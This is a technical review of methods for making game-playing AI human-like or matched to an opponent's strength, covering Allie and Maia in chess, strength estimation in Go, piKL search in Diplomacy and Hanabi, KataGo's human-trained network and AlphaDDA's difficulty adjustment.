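An error of 49 points corresponds to a score of 57 or 43 out of 100, which most players would accept as an even match. Maia's average error of 146 corresponds to about 70 or 30.

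Chance probably accounts for some of the remaining 49-point error. If the games were spread evenly over the five programs and eight rating groups, each program played about 190 games per group. Even a perfectly matched program would show an average error of around 20 points over that many games. The strongest groups probably had fewer games, since a rating of 2,500 is above 99.6% of players on Lichess. The lead over the versions without search is much too large to be due to chance. The lead over fixed search is less certain, and roughly half of it comes from the top group.

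Adaptive search also made Allie slightly worse at matching beginners' strength. Against players rated 1,100, Allie performed at 1,134 without search and 1,196 with adaptive search, which seems to have had its largest error at this level. A designer who cared only about beginners would do better without the search.

### Predicting strong players without matching them

Against players rated above 2,400, Allie without search scored 11.1% and Maia 12.5%. Maia's low score is understandable because its strongest network learned from 1,900-rated players. Allie, however, learned from games at every level and received its opponent's rating as an input. It also predicts strong players' moves about as accurately as those of other players, so its low score needs a different explanation.

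Most moves don't decide a game. Suppose a strong player makes a losing blunder once every 200 moves, and a model of that player makes one every 50. Over a 40-move game, the player has an 18% chance of blundering at least once and the model has a 55% chance. But the two will agree on nearly all their other moves, and a difference of 1.5 percentage points in the blunder rate barely changes an accuracy of 56%.

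The extra blunders have two likely sources. One is the random drawing of moves, which sometimes produces a bad one. The greedy version avoids this and performed better against the strongest group, at 2,260, but it still lost 75% of its games against players above 2,400. The other source is probably a lack of calculation, which also limited Maia-3's predictions of the strongest players. A 2,038-rated player who beat the version without search wrote that its loss of a piece "seemed to come out of nowhere".

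Search supplies some of that calculation, and it improves Allie's results much more than its accuracy. Both kinds of search raised move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Against 2,500-rated players, fixed search improved Allie's performance by about 180 points and adaptive search by about 390, so two programs with the same accuracy were about 210 points apart in strength. The gains in accuracy came from players rated 2,300 and above, which fits the idea that calculation matters most at that level, though Monroe and colleagues counted only 205 test positions above 2,850.

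### Resigning and taking time

Allie resigns when its policy gives resignation a higher probability than any legal move and its value function scores its position below −0.9. On recorded games, this rule produced a resignation in 86.4% of the positions where the human resigned and in 0.1% of those where the human played on.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because people play on in nearly every position. In the test set for Dziwniel and Lu's clock-reading network, players resigned in 0.5% of positions. At that rate, Allie would match about four of the five resignations in 1,000 positions and would resign once where the person played on. That is still a good result. Dziwniel and Lu's network caught only 45% of resignations, and 29% of the resignations it predicted were real, although their games included faster time controls and may have been harder to predict.

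Allie's predicted thinking times correlated with the times people took (r = 0.697), accounting for about half of the variation. But players complained that the bot sometimes thought for a long time when there was only one reasonable move. One player, rated 1,998, found it strange that Allie took a few seconds to capture a rook at the end of a combination, when a person would have planned the capture in advance.

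Dziwniel and Lu attribute this to the fact that Allie predicts one time for each position, regardless of which move it will play. Their numbers only weakly support that explanation. Their network's predictions were off by an average of 2.33 seconds when it was given the move and 2.43 seconds when it averaged over the likely moves. Removing the clock raised the error much more, to 3.45 seconds. Allie's network receives the time control but not the time remaining.

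The squared error in Allie's training probably contributes too, because it rewards predicting the mean. If nine out of ten people recapture after 1 second and the tenth takes 21, the mean is 3 seconds, so a bot that always waits 3 seconds is slower than nine of them. Dziwniel and Lu avoided this by predicting a probability for each whole number of seconds up to 120.

### What the players thought

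In an optional survey after each game, 28.9% of respondents strongly agreed that Allie played like a human, slightly more than the 24.8% for Maia. The difference in enjoyment was substantial, with 38.6% strongly agreeing that they had enjoyed playing Allie, compared with 27.5% for Maia. Everyone knew that they were playing a bot, and players noticed that this mattered. A 2,004-rated player criticized Allie for trading pieces when it was already a piece down, then added that in an ordinary game they would not have suspected anything. Zhang and colleagues suggest a blind test as the next step.

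Another common complaint was that Allie blundered late in the game. Zhang and colleagues point out that its accuracy rises towards the end. But they measured accuracy on its top choices and left out positions with under 30 seconds on the clock, so Allie could still blunder often late in live games. Its training games did include time scrambles, most of which happen late. Since the network has no access to the clock, it will presumably sometimes blunder like someone in a hurry even when it has plenty of time.

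All of this applies to blitz. People think longer and make fewer mistakes in slower games, and far fewer of those games are available for training. According to the project's code page, ippolito-cmu's *Allie the Chess Bot*, a second version supports all time controls and performs significantly better, but the page gives no results.

### Estimating a player's strength from the moves

Allie needs to know its opponent's rating. Lichess supplies one, but a newcomer has no reliable rating, and Elo ratings take many games to settle because they use only the results. A player's moves contain more information than the results do. In *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, Chen, Shih and Wu (2025) trained a network to estimate strength from moves alone, mainly in the board game Go.

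Their network gives every move in every position a strength score β. To turn scores into probabilities they used the Bradley-Terry model, in which i beats j with probability

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. It is hard to judge a player's strength from a single move, so in each training step Chen and colleagues took seven moves from each of 11 ranks and averaged the scores within each rank. They then trained the model to put these averages in order, with the strongest rank highest. They also added a twelfth rank below all the others, made up of random legal moves.

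The network ranks an unknown set of games by averaging the scores of all the moves and picking the rank with the nearest average. It picked the right rank more than 80% of the time with 15 games and 97.5% of the time with 100. If being off by one rank counts as correct, it reached nearly 80% with a single game. An ordinary classifier, trained to predict the rank directly from a move, reached only 49% with 100 games. The method also worked for ranks left out of training. After training on only the strongest and weakest ranks, the network needed 38 games to pass 80% on all 11.

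*Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by estimating how likely players at various levels would be to make the same moves. It used policies that imitate people at nine or ten levels, including the nine Maia networks for chess, and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities each policy gave to the player's moves. A second model combined these averages with Chen and colleagues' score and a strong engine's estimate of how much the moves lost. With 20 games, accuracy rose from 84% to 92% in Go and from 80% to 86% in chess.

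Two of that study's results are surprising. The engine's measure of mistakes added almost nothing to accuracy, which was 92% in Go and 85% in chess without it. And the policies of much weaker players were the most useful for telling the strongest players apart. An 8 dan and a 9 dan (the top two ranks) both play moves that a 7 dan would consider, but the 9 dan plays more moves that would hardly occur to a 1 dan.

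Both studies probably make the task look easier than it would be in practice. They drew games at random from all players at a given rank, so 15 games could come from 15 different people, whose quirks average out. A program trying to find one newcomer's level would see the same person's quirks in all 15 games.

### Steering the search towards a rank

Chen and colleagues also used the strength score to control how well a program plays. They changed the search formula to

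Q(a) + k × (P(a) − w × D(a)) × √N / (1 + N(a))

D(a) is the gap between the average strength score of the moves explored after a and the target rank's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The weight w sets how much this gap counts. Moves that are too strong for the target rank are penalized just like moves that are too weak. The target score changes with the move number because players of all ranks score about the same in the opening.

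The random moves in training were essential. A search explores many moves that people never play, and a network trained only on human moves scores them unreliably. Without the random rank, the program won no more than 6% of its games against a fixed opponent (the full program set to 5 dan) at any rank setting. With it, the win rate fell from 74% at the 9 dan setting to 4% at the weakest.

The full program chose the same move as the human in 51.3% of Go positions. An older method, which picks moves at random with probabilities that depend on how often the search visited them, matched the human's move in 42.6%. The version without the random rank was the most accurate, at 52.9%, but it couldn't adjust its strength.

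The program's settings are closer together in playing strength than the ratings they are named after. Set to a rating of about 2,500, it scored 84.8% against itself set to about 1,700, while a person with the higher rating would be expected to score 99% against a person with the lower one. At the weakest setting, about 1,100, it scored 17.2% against the 1,700 setting, while a person would be expected to score 3%. By the Elo formula, the settings cover a range of about 570 points, although their labels span 1,400. The settings are in the right order, but the labels can't all be accurate. Chen and colleagues tested playing strength only in games between programs, so they did not establish which settings, if any, would give a person of the same rating an even game.

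## piKL, a method that keeps strong play close to human play

Allie needed search to keep up with strong players, and its search stayed close to the human policy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) had already developed a general method for this, called piKL, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They designed it in response to shortcomings in the two usual ways of training an agent.

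Agents that learn by imitation play like humans but are often weaker than the people they imitate. The 1,900 version of Maia plays below its own rating band except in bullet games, where players have almost no time to plan. Go programs that learned from masters' games reached only mid-expert level on online servers. Agents that learn by self-play are strong, but people find their moves hard to understand. Versions of KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, matched only 35 to 43% of professionals' moves, while a network that learned from professional games matched 57.8%.

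Much of the research on piKL uses games in which players have to cooperate, because strange moves do more harm there. Players can't support a plan they don't understand, so a partner's strange move loses points, whereas an opponent's may just be annoying.

### Reward minus a penalty

For a single decision, piKL looks for the policy π that maximizes

expected reward − λ × KL(π‖τ)

Here τ is the anchor policy, usually a network that imitates people. The KL divergence measures how far π departs from it:

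KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a))

The sum runs over all actions a. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows when π often chooses actions that τ rarely chooses. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the anchor.

The best policy has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(u(a)/λ)

where u(a) is the reward for action a, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. To see where this comes from, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one action to another. At the best policy no such move can help, so u(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must have the same value for every action. Solving for π(a) gives the formula.

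Suppose a player has three possible moves. Most people (70%) choose the one that loses, 25% choose the one that draws, and 5% choose the one that wins.

| Move | Anchor | Reward | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 70% | 0 | 68.8% | 56.1% | 0.06% |
| Less common | 25% | 0.5 | 25.8% | 33.0% | 3.3% |
| Rare | 5% | 1 | 5.4% | 10.9% | 96.7% |
| Expected reward | 0.18 | | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
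| KL divergence | 0 | | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 2.79 |

At λ = 10 the agent plays almost exactly like the anchor, and at λ = 0.1 it nearly always finds the win.

λ is measured in units of reward. If one action earns λ more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. At λ = 0.1 the winning move leads the losing one by ten times λ, which multiplies its odds by about 22,000. The anchor's preference of 14 to 1 for the losing move hardly matters then. The only actions the penalty rules out completely are those to which the anchor gives no probability at all, so it can fail to restrain an agent when the rewards are large enough.

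AlphaStar, a program that reached expert level at the video game *StarCraft II*, had earlier been trained with a penalty of this kind to help it explore and keep its strategies varied. Jacob and colleagues used the penalty to make the agent's play more human.

### Tree search already does something similar

Ordinary MCTS also keeps an agent close to a policy. Allie's search formula, which AlphaZero also uses, adds to each move's average value Q(a) a bonus based on its probability under a policy, here written τ. A constant c sets the size of the bonus, and N counts the visits to all moves. The agent then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the shares of visits approximate the policy that maximizes

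Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × KL(τ‖π), with λ = c × √N / (A + N)

where A is the number of legal moves. Once N is much larger than A, λ is roughly c/√N, so a search four times as long halves the pull of the anchor.

Jacob and colleagues cite this result but print it differently. In their main text, the penalty has a plus sign and λ grows in proportion to c√N, and neither can be right. With a plus sign there is no best policy, because KL(τ‖π) grows without limit as the probability π gives to any move the anchor plays approaches zero. The scaling doesn't fit their own results. Their searches ran for about 50 rounds, so at c = 2 it would make λ about 14. Since values run only from −1 to 1, the search would hardly change the policy, yet it scored 88% against the same network without search. Their appendix keeps the plus sign but has λ falling to about c/√N, or 0.29 for the same search. The agents ran standard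 MCTS, so these errors don't affect the results of their games.

The penalty in MCTS also reverses the two policies, using KL(τ‖π) instead of KL(π‖τ). The best policy is then λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. This order penalizes an agent more heavily for neglecting moves that people often play. In the three-move example at λ = 0.1, the common losing move would keep 7% of the probability instead of 0.06%, and the win would get 88%. Jacob and colleagues did not find the choice between the two forms critical in practice.

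### Better predictions and stronger play in chess and Go

Maia's developers had found that search made their networks worse at predicting people. Jacob and colleagues suspected that the search settings, which came from an ordinary engine, were the cause. They added 50 rounds of search to three of the Maia networks and to a Go network they had trained on about 73,000 professional games. They tried five values of c. For Maia 1900 and the Go network, they also played 1,000 games at each value between the network with search and the same network without it.

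| | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, moves matched | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500, moves matched | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900, moves matched | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Maia 1900, score against no search | | 72.2% | 79.5% | 88.0% | 92.2% | 94.4% |
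| Go network, moves matched | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Go network, score against no search | | 73.2% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 94.6% | 96.4% |

For Maia 1900 and the Go network, lowering c to 2 improves both prediction and strength. Lowering it further makes the agent even stronger but less human-like. Even at c = 1, both networks predict human moves better with search than without it, and they win more than 90% of the points.

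The likely reason is again that strong players calculate. For Maia 1100, the best setting gained only 0.2 points, about twice the standard error. Search also helped more when players had more time to think, which fits this explanation. It improved predictions of 1,900-rated players by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points in fifteen-minute games with extra time for each move, although the second figure is less precise.

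Search also slightly improved the predicted probabilities, not just the top choice. The average log-likelihood for Maia 1900 rose from −1.440 to −1.418 at c = 2.

Search raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, but its score of 88% corresponds to a gain of about 350 Elo points. Most of that gain must come from finding better moves rather than from preventing random blunders. In those games, both sides drew their moves at random from their policies, which can produce such blunders. When both sides played at a temperature of 0.3, which makes them much rarer, search still scored 86.1%.

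Jacob and colleagues did not test these agents against people. They expected that a well-tuned search could close the gap of hundreds of Elo points between Maia 1900 and the players it imitates. Allie's later games on Lichess support this, since search brought Allie much closer in strength to its strongest opponents.

### When everyone moves at once

Tree search works in chess because players take turns and see the whole board. In Diplomacy, a board game about the conquest of Europe, seven players write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them at the same time. The best orders depend on what the other players are about to do, and a predictable player is easy to exploit. The piKL research used the no-press version, which forbids conversation, so players can signal their intentions only through their orders.

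For such games Jacob and colleagues designed piKL-hedge. It builds on hedge, an older algorithm that replays a single decision many times and gradually gives more probability to the actions that would have done well. Each turn works like this:

1. For every player, sample up to 30 plausible actions from a network that imitates people. One action is a full set of orders for all of that player's units.
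2. Give each player a policy over those actions, using the formula below.
3. Draw one action for each player from these policies.
4. Use a value function to estimate what each candidate action would have earned against the actions just drawn for the others, and update its running average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times, average each player's policies over all the rounds, and draw the agent's real orders from its own average.

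The formula in step 2 is

π(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ))

Here Q(a) is the running average for action a, and κ shrinks towards zero over the rounds. A large κ spreads the probability widely across actions, which keeps a few lucky early rounds from determining the choice. Once κ is negligible, the formula becomes τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), the same as for a single decision. Every player in the simulation has an anchor, so the agent plans against opponents who behave roughly like people.

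Jacob and colleagues proved two theorems about the averaged policies. One limits how far the agent can stray from its anchor. After enough rounds, the KL divergence between the two is at most D/λ, where D is the range of possible rewards. This holds because the agent could always play the anchor and incur no penalty, so its penalty never exceeds the reward it could gain by deviating.

The other theorem applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, the policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain more than λ × log(1/p) by switching. Here p is the anchor's probability for its least likely action.

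These guarantees are useful at opposite ends of the range of λ. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the anchor policy's rarest action has a probability of 5%. At λ = 10, the KL divergence is tightly limited to 0.1, but the equilibrium guarantee allows a player to gain up to 30 by switching policies, which is no restriction because the gain can't exceed 1. At λ = 0.1, a player can gain at most 0.3 by switching, but the limit on the divergence is 10, and no policy's divergence from this anchor can exceed 3.

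Diplomacy has seven players, so the equilibrium theorem doesn't cover it. The experiments used λ values of 0.1 or less, and the other theorem gives only a weak guarantee at values that small. The evidence for piKL-hedge in Diplomacy therefore comes from its experimental results.

### Results in Diplomacy

Players in these experiments share a total score of 100%, in proportion to the squares of the number of supply centres they hold. Seven equal players would average 14.3% each. One piKL-hedge agent played against six copies of the imitation policy, with these results:

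| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| Hedge without an anchor | 46.5% |

In Diplomacy, the agent at λ = 0.1 predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much, according to the paper's text (its table gives nearly 1.5). Strength and human-likeness conflicted only between 0.1 and 0.001, where lowering λ made the agent stronger but less human-like. Lowering λ below 0.001 made it both weaker and less human-like. The agent at λ = 0.001 predicted human orders about 6% better than search without an anchor, and also scored higher.

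An anchor can make an agent stronger because its results depend so much on how the other players behave. Search without an anchor assumes that opponents play an equilibrium, which the six imitation policies did not. The advantage was smaller in a mixed pool of eight bots, where the agent at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and the best agent without an anchor averaged 31.3%. Each average had a standard error of 0.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

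### Diplodocus

The next step was to train an agent with piKL instead of adding it to a finished imitation policy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built on the team's earlier agent DORA, which had learned by self-play without human games. DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but with seven players it did well only among copies of itself, because self-play had led it to conventions that other players didn't share.

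The new agent, Diplodocus, differs from DORA in how it searches. piKL-hedge uses one value of λ for everyone. In Diplodocus, each simulated player draws a λ at random in every round of the search, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The search therefore accounts for a mixture of opponents, from players who follow human habits to players who mostly pick the best action. After the search, the agent chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 so that its openings are varied and more like those of human players.

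Diplodocus trains by playing against itself, searching on every turn. One network learns from the search to estimate the value of positions, and another learns to suggest actions. The anchor stays fixed, so the simulated players don't drift away from human play the way DORA did. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions with different mixtures of λ values. Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1.

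They then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one bot. Everyone was anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a bot but not which one. The bots were the two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, an agent trained to maximize its score against the plain imitation policy. Each bot played 50 games. The ranks below are among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

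| Agent | Rank by Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% |

A person with 13 games and an average of 25% came second. Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players, or even that it beats BRBot. A contractor also ended some of the first 80 or so games too early by mistake. But Diplodocus scored twice as high as DORA, which is much harder to explain by luck. In a separate test among bots, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 29% and 28%, while the next best agent averaged 20%.

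Three expert players also reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and all three picked a version of it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

None of this shows that Diplodocus plays like a person. At λ = 0.0001, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point in expected score multiplies an action's odds by 22,000, so the anchor decides little more than near-ties. Bakhtin and colleagues found that Diplodocus-High's policy network still predicted human orders well after training, but that network only proposes actions, and the search chooses among them. Human data mostly helped Diplodocus score more points by making its predictions of the human players more realistic.

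### Hanabi, where the human is a partner

In the card game Hanabi, all the players are on the same team. Each can see the others' cards but not their own, and they have to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. They can give each other only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, so experienced players read extra meaning into each one. The best score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores 0. A partner with unfamiliar conventions can ruin a game even if its reasoning is excellent.

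Here, Jacob and colleagues first tested piKL in games between two copies of the same agent. The agent started from a policy trained on about 236,000 human games.

| Agent | Human moves matched | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| λ = 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| Search without an anchor | 25.3% | 20.2 |

These λ values are larger than those in Diplomacy because the points are on a bigger scale. At λ = 10, the agent predicted people at least as well as imitation, and its score rose from 8.8 to 15.2. As in Diplomacy, removing the anchor made the team worse. Part of the reason is that each agent's search assumes its partner plays the imitation policy, and this assumption becomes less accurate as both agents move away from that policy.

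Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, went on to test an agent with human partners. Their system, piKL3, applies the penalty in three places:

1. Agents with λ values spread around 1, 2, 5 and 10 play 250,000 games. A network learns to imitate them, which gives a model of human-like partners at several levels of skill.
2. A second agent learns by reinforcement to score well with those partners, with a weak pull towards human moves (λ = 0.1). Without that pull, it might learn odd moves that happen to work only with this particular model.
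3. During real games the agent also searches, staying close to what it learned in step 2, mainly to avoid disasters in positions unlike any from its training.

In the first experiment, 56 people of all levels each played with three partners in random order: piKL3, a simpler agent trained to partner with a plain imitation policy, and a human expert. The participants didn't know who their partners were, and the agents paused before moving so they would be harder to recognize. Teams averaged 17.2 points with piKL3, 16.7 with the simpler agent and 14.5 with the human expert. The difference between the two agents is negligible. Even their lead over the experts is uncertain, since each average has a standard error of about 1.3 or more.

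Results differed by skill, although the groups were small. Beginners averaged about 9 points with an expert and 14 to 15 with either agent. Experts averaged 23.1 with another expert and 19.3 with piKL3. Experts share conventions from online forums, which presumably help them play with each other but confuse beginners. The agents learned from a broader mix of players.

In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they had. With piKL3 they averaged 22.2 points and reached a perfect 25 in 32% of games, compared with 21.2 points and 23% with the simpler agent. Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 and 0.058 for these differences, both slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. They didn't have the budget to test the three steps separately, so nobody knows which of them helped.

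### KataGo's human-trained network

The most accessible use of piKL today is in KataGo. In July 2024 its developers released an additional network that predicts human moves, described in KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*. Users choose a rank to imitate, from beginners at 20 kyu to experts at 9 dan. According to the forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, they can also choose a year, as far back as 1800, to imitate the professionals of that time. In one position the network predicted that a 20 kyu player would follow the opponent's last move, while a 9 dan player would attack a weak point elsewhere. Analysis confirmed that the attack was one of the best moves.

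KataGo's documentation, *Analysis Engine*, recommends imitating players of a given rank by picking moves at random according to the network's probabilities, without search. Even a few rounds of search can make the program too strong for a weak rank, because it then solves tactics those players would miss. At high dan ranks, the network alone starts to fall short of the players it imitates, as Maia and Allie did with strong chess players.

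For stronger play in a human style, the documentation suggests drawing moves with probability proportional to

human probability × e^(utility / 0.5)

This is piKL's formula for a single decision with λ = 0.5, and the setting that controls it has "PiklLambda" in its name. Utility runs roughly from −1 to 1, so giving up 25 percentage points of winning chances cuts a move's odds relative to the best move by a factor of 2.7, and giving up 50 points cuts them by a factor of 7.4. KataGo adjusts human-like move choices using utilities from its main network, which is superhuman. The chess experiments instead used values that Maia had learned from human games.

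There is little independent evidence on how well the rank settings work. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) found that the model did not play at the desired strength when it always chose the top move or when it drew moves in exact proportion to their probabilities. A setting between the two worked better, contrary to the documentation's advice. They also made the moves more human-like by adjusting each move's probability for its distance from the previous move.

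A beginner reported a similar experience in the forum thread *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?* The player estimated their own rank at 18 to 20 kyu but routinely beat the network set as high as 10 kyu, and was sure they could not beat a real 10 kyu player. This is a single report, and the player wondered whether the configuration was wrong. But the complaint is plausible, because drawing moves at random can produce isolated blunders, as it probably did for Allie.

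KataGo is still under development, and its developers released a new version, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), in May 2026. In July 2026, the only human-trained network listed in KataGo's *Extra Networks* was still the one from 2024. The developers have since added an example configuration for "possibly mildly-superhuman" play that keeps some human style.

### Still playing to win

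All these systems reward the agent for winning or scoring points. The anchor affects how the agent plays, and λ affects how well it does. A designer could adjust λ until the agent scored 50% against a particular player, but the agent would still try to win as far as its penalty allowed, and with the same λ it would usually beat a weaker player. Allie gets close to even scores by changing its anchor to suit the opponent's rating, but its search still looks for wins.

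The formula works with any reward, though. In the three-move example, the moves led to a loss, a draw and a win, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the designer instead penalizes each result by its distance from a draw, so the rewards become −0.5, 0 and −0.5. With the same anchor and penalty, at λ = 0.1, the agent then chooses the drawing move 98% of the time and the winning move 0.1% of the time.

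## AlphaDDA and Minibal, programs that aim for an even game

Some researchers have made an even result the agent's goal and call this balanced play. In *Challenge-Sensitive Action Selection*, Andrade, Ramalho and colleagues (2005) decided against the obvious way to train a fighting-game agent for this, which is to reward it for keeping the game close. The agent would have to learn the right level from each player, so it couldn't challenge an expert straight away. It might also learn to hit the player hard and then stand still, undefended, until the player had evened the score.

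### Playing the sixth-best action

Andrade and colleagues split the problem in two instead. The agent learns to win, and a separate rule decides how well it plays.

The agent learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it corrects the entry:

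new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + 0.5 × (r + 0.9 × M − old Q(s, a))

Here r is the life the opponent just lost minus the life the agent just lost, and M is the highest value in the table for the next situation. The game, *Knock'Em*, has 13 actions, such as kicking, blocking and jumping away. A few facts, including the distance between the fighters and whether a fireball is on its way, define about 1,000 possible situations.

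The finished table ranks the 13 actions in every situation. An agent that plays to win takes the top one. The adaptive agent starts with the sixth-best and reviews its choice about ten times per fight:

- If it has less life than the player, it moves up a rank, to the fifth-best action.
- If it leads by 10 or more of the 100 life points, it moves down a rank.
- Otherwise it stays where it is.

(One passage in the paper gives the first two directions the wrong way round.)

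Andrade and colleagues preferred this to mixing in random actions, which look strange in a fight, such as jumping backwards when nothing threatens the fighter or punching from across the ring. But a ranking doesn't show whether the second-best action is nearly as good as the best or much worse. In a chess position where only one move avoids a loss, an agent set to play the second-best move loses at once, as a weakened Stockfish sometimes does. One poor action does less harm in a fighting game, because the fighter loses only part of its life.

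The adaptive agent fought each of three programs 30 times: a scripted fighter, one that acted at random, and a trained agent that played to win. Without the adjustment, the agent beat the scripted and random fighters by more than 50 life points on average. With it, the agent's average margin was +0.4 against the scripted fighter, +4.5 against the random one, and −7.3 against the agent that played to win.

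None of these three margins differed significantly from zero, and Andrade and colleagues concluded that the agent had matched all three opponents. Thirty fights are too few to show that, since the 95% confidence interval for the margin of −7.3 runs from about −16 to +1. The margins of single fights also had a standard deviation of more than 20 points, so many fights weren't close.

### AlphaDDA, which weakens itself when it is ahead

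Board games have no life points to show who is winning, so a program has to estimate it. AlphaZero's value function does this. In *AlphaDDA* (DDA stands for dynamic difficulty adjustment), Fujita (2021) trained AlphaZero networks to play Connect4, Othello and a smaller version of Othello, then used their value estimates to control how well the program plays. The program averages its estimates over its last few turns to get a number v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

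AlphaDDA1 searches less when it is ahead. The number of search rounds is

10^(−A × (v + B)), rounded up, with a fixed maximum

In Connect4, A is 2, B is −1.4 and the maximum is 200 rounds of search. A certain win gives 10^0.8, which rounds up to 7 rounds, and v = 0.5 gives 64. An even game would give 631, so the program runs the maximum of 200. Searching beyond about 40 rounds hardly made the program stronger, so it plays at nearly full strength until v passes 0.6.

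AlphaDDA2 damages its own network with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. In Connect4, the probability of switching off a unit is 10 × (v − 0.2), kept between 0 and 0.95. The probability reaches its maximum at v = 0.295, so in practice dropout is either off or nearly total. The program always computes v with the undamaged network.

AlphaDDA3 changes the search formula to favour positions worth −v. If the program has been ahead by 0.8, it looks for positions where it is behind by 0.8, so that the average is near zero.

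Each version played 100 games against each opponent. These are the results in Othello, given as wins, draws and losses for AlphaDDA. The opponents' ratings come from a tournament they played against each other.

| Opponent | Rating | AlphaDDA1 | AlphaDDA2 | AlphaDDA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,970 | 56 / 0 / 44 | 47 / 3 / 50 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| MCTS, 300 rounds | 1,618 | 35 / 5 / 60 | 35 / 3 / 62 | 0 / 4 / 96 |
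| MCTS, 100 rounds | 1,534 | 52 / 5 / 43 | 55 / 8 / 37 | 1 / 7 / 92 |
| Minimax, 3 plies | 1,422 | 64 / 4 / 32 | 74 / 4 / 22 | 13 / 20 / 67 |
| Random moves | 954 | 96 / 1 / 3 | 99 / 0 / 1 | 43 / 19 / 38 |

Fujita concluded that AlphaDDA1 and AlphaDDA2 can adjust to all these opponents except the random one, which is weaker than AlphaZero's network even when the network does almost no search.

However, AlphaDDA1 may have adapted much less than this suggests. The formula used for Allie can convert its scores into performance ratings. Against the four weaker opponents, whose own ratings run from 1,618 down to 954, AlphaDDA1 performed at 1,529, 1,565, 1,537 and 1,530. A program with a fixed rating of 1,540 would have scored almost exactly the same against them. AlphaDDA1 performed clearly better only against AlphaZero, at 2,012, presumably because it was seldom far enough ahead to weaken itself.

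The tuning may explain this. Fujita tried many settings of A, B and the other parameters and kept those with the smallest gap between wins and losses, summed over the five opponents. A program of fixed strength can do fairly well on that measure by being about as strong as the middle opponent, which was rated 1,534.

The tuning also required many games. For AlphaDDA1 in Connect4, Fujita tested 180 settings over 200 games each, or 36,000 games in total, and each new type of game needs its own tuning. The chosen settings also worked against three opponents that Fujita had left out of the tuning. In Connect4, AlphaDDA1 won between 32% and 68% of its games against them.

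### Even scores from uneven games

One of Fujita's example games, played in Connect4, shows how AlphaDDA1 can lose. It estimated that it was certain to win, so it ran only seven rounds of search. Its opponent was threatening to complete a line of four on the next move. AlphaDDA1 failed to block it and lost, although looking two plies ahead would have been enough to see the threat.

*Improving Dynamic Strength Adjustment of AlphaDDA with Ensemble Algorithms* (Kubota, 2024) checked how close the games were before they ended. Kubota replayed the Othello matches and had Edax, a very strong Othello program, evaluate every position in discs. The match results were similar to Fujita's, but the positions were lopsided. After the opening, AlphaDDA1's games averaged 14 to 23 discs from even on a 64-square board, depending on the opponent. Against the 100-round MCTS program, AlphaDDA1 won 59 games and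 lost 36, and the average position was 23 discs from even.

Against the weaker opponents, AlphaDDA1 usually built up a lead until about move 25 or 30, then played worse as the end approached. A person playing it would be losing badly by the middle of the game and would then benefit from a run of poor moves. Its lead probably grows because AlphaZero's value estimates who will win rather than the margin, so it barely distinguishes a small lead from a large one.

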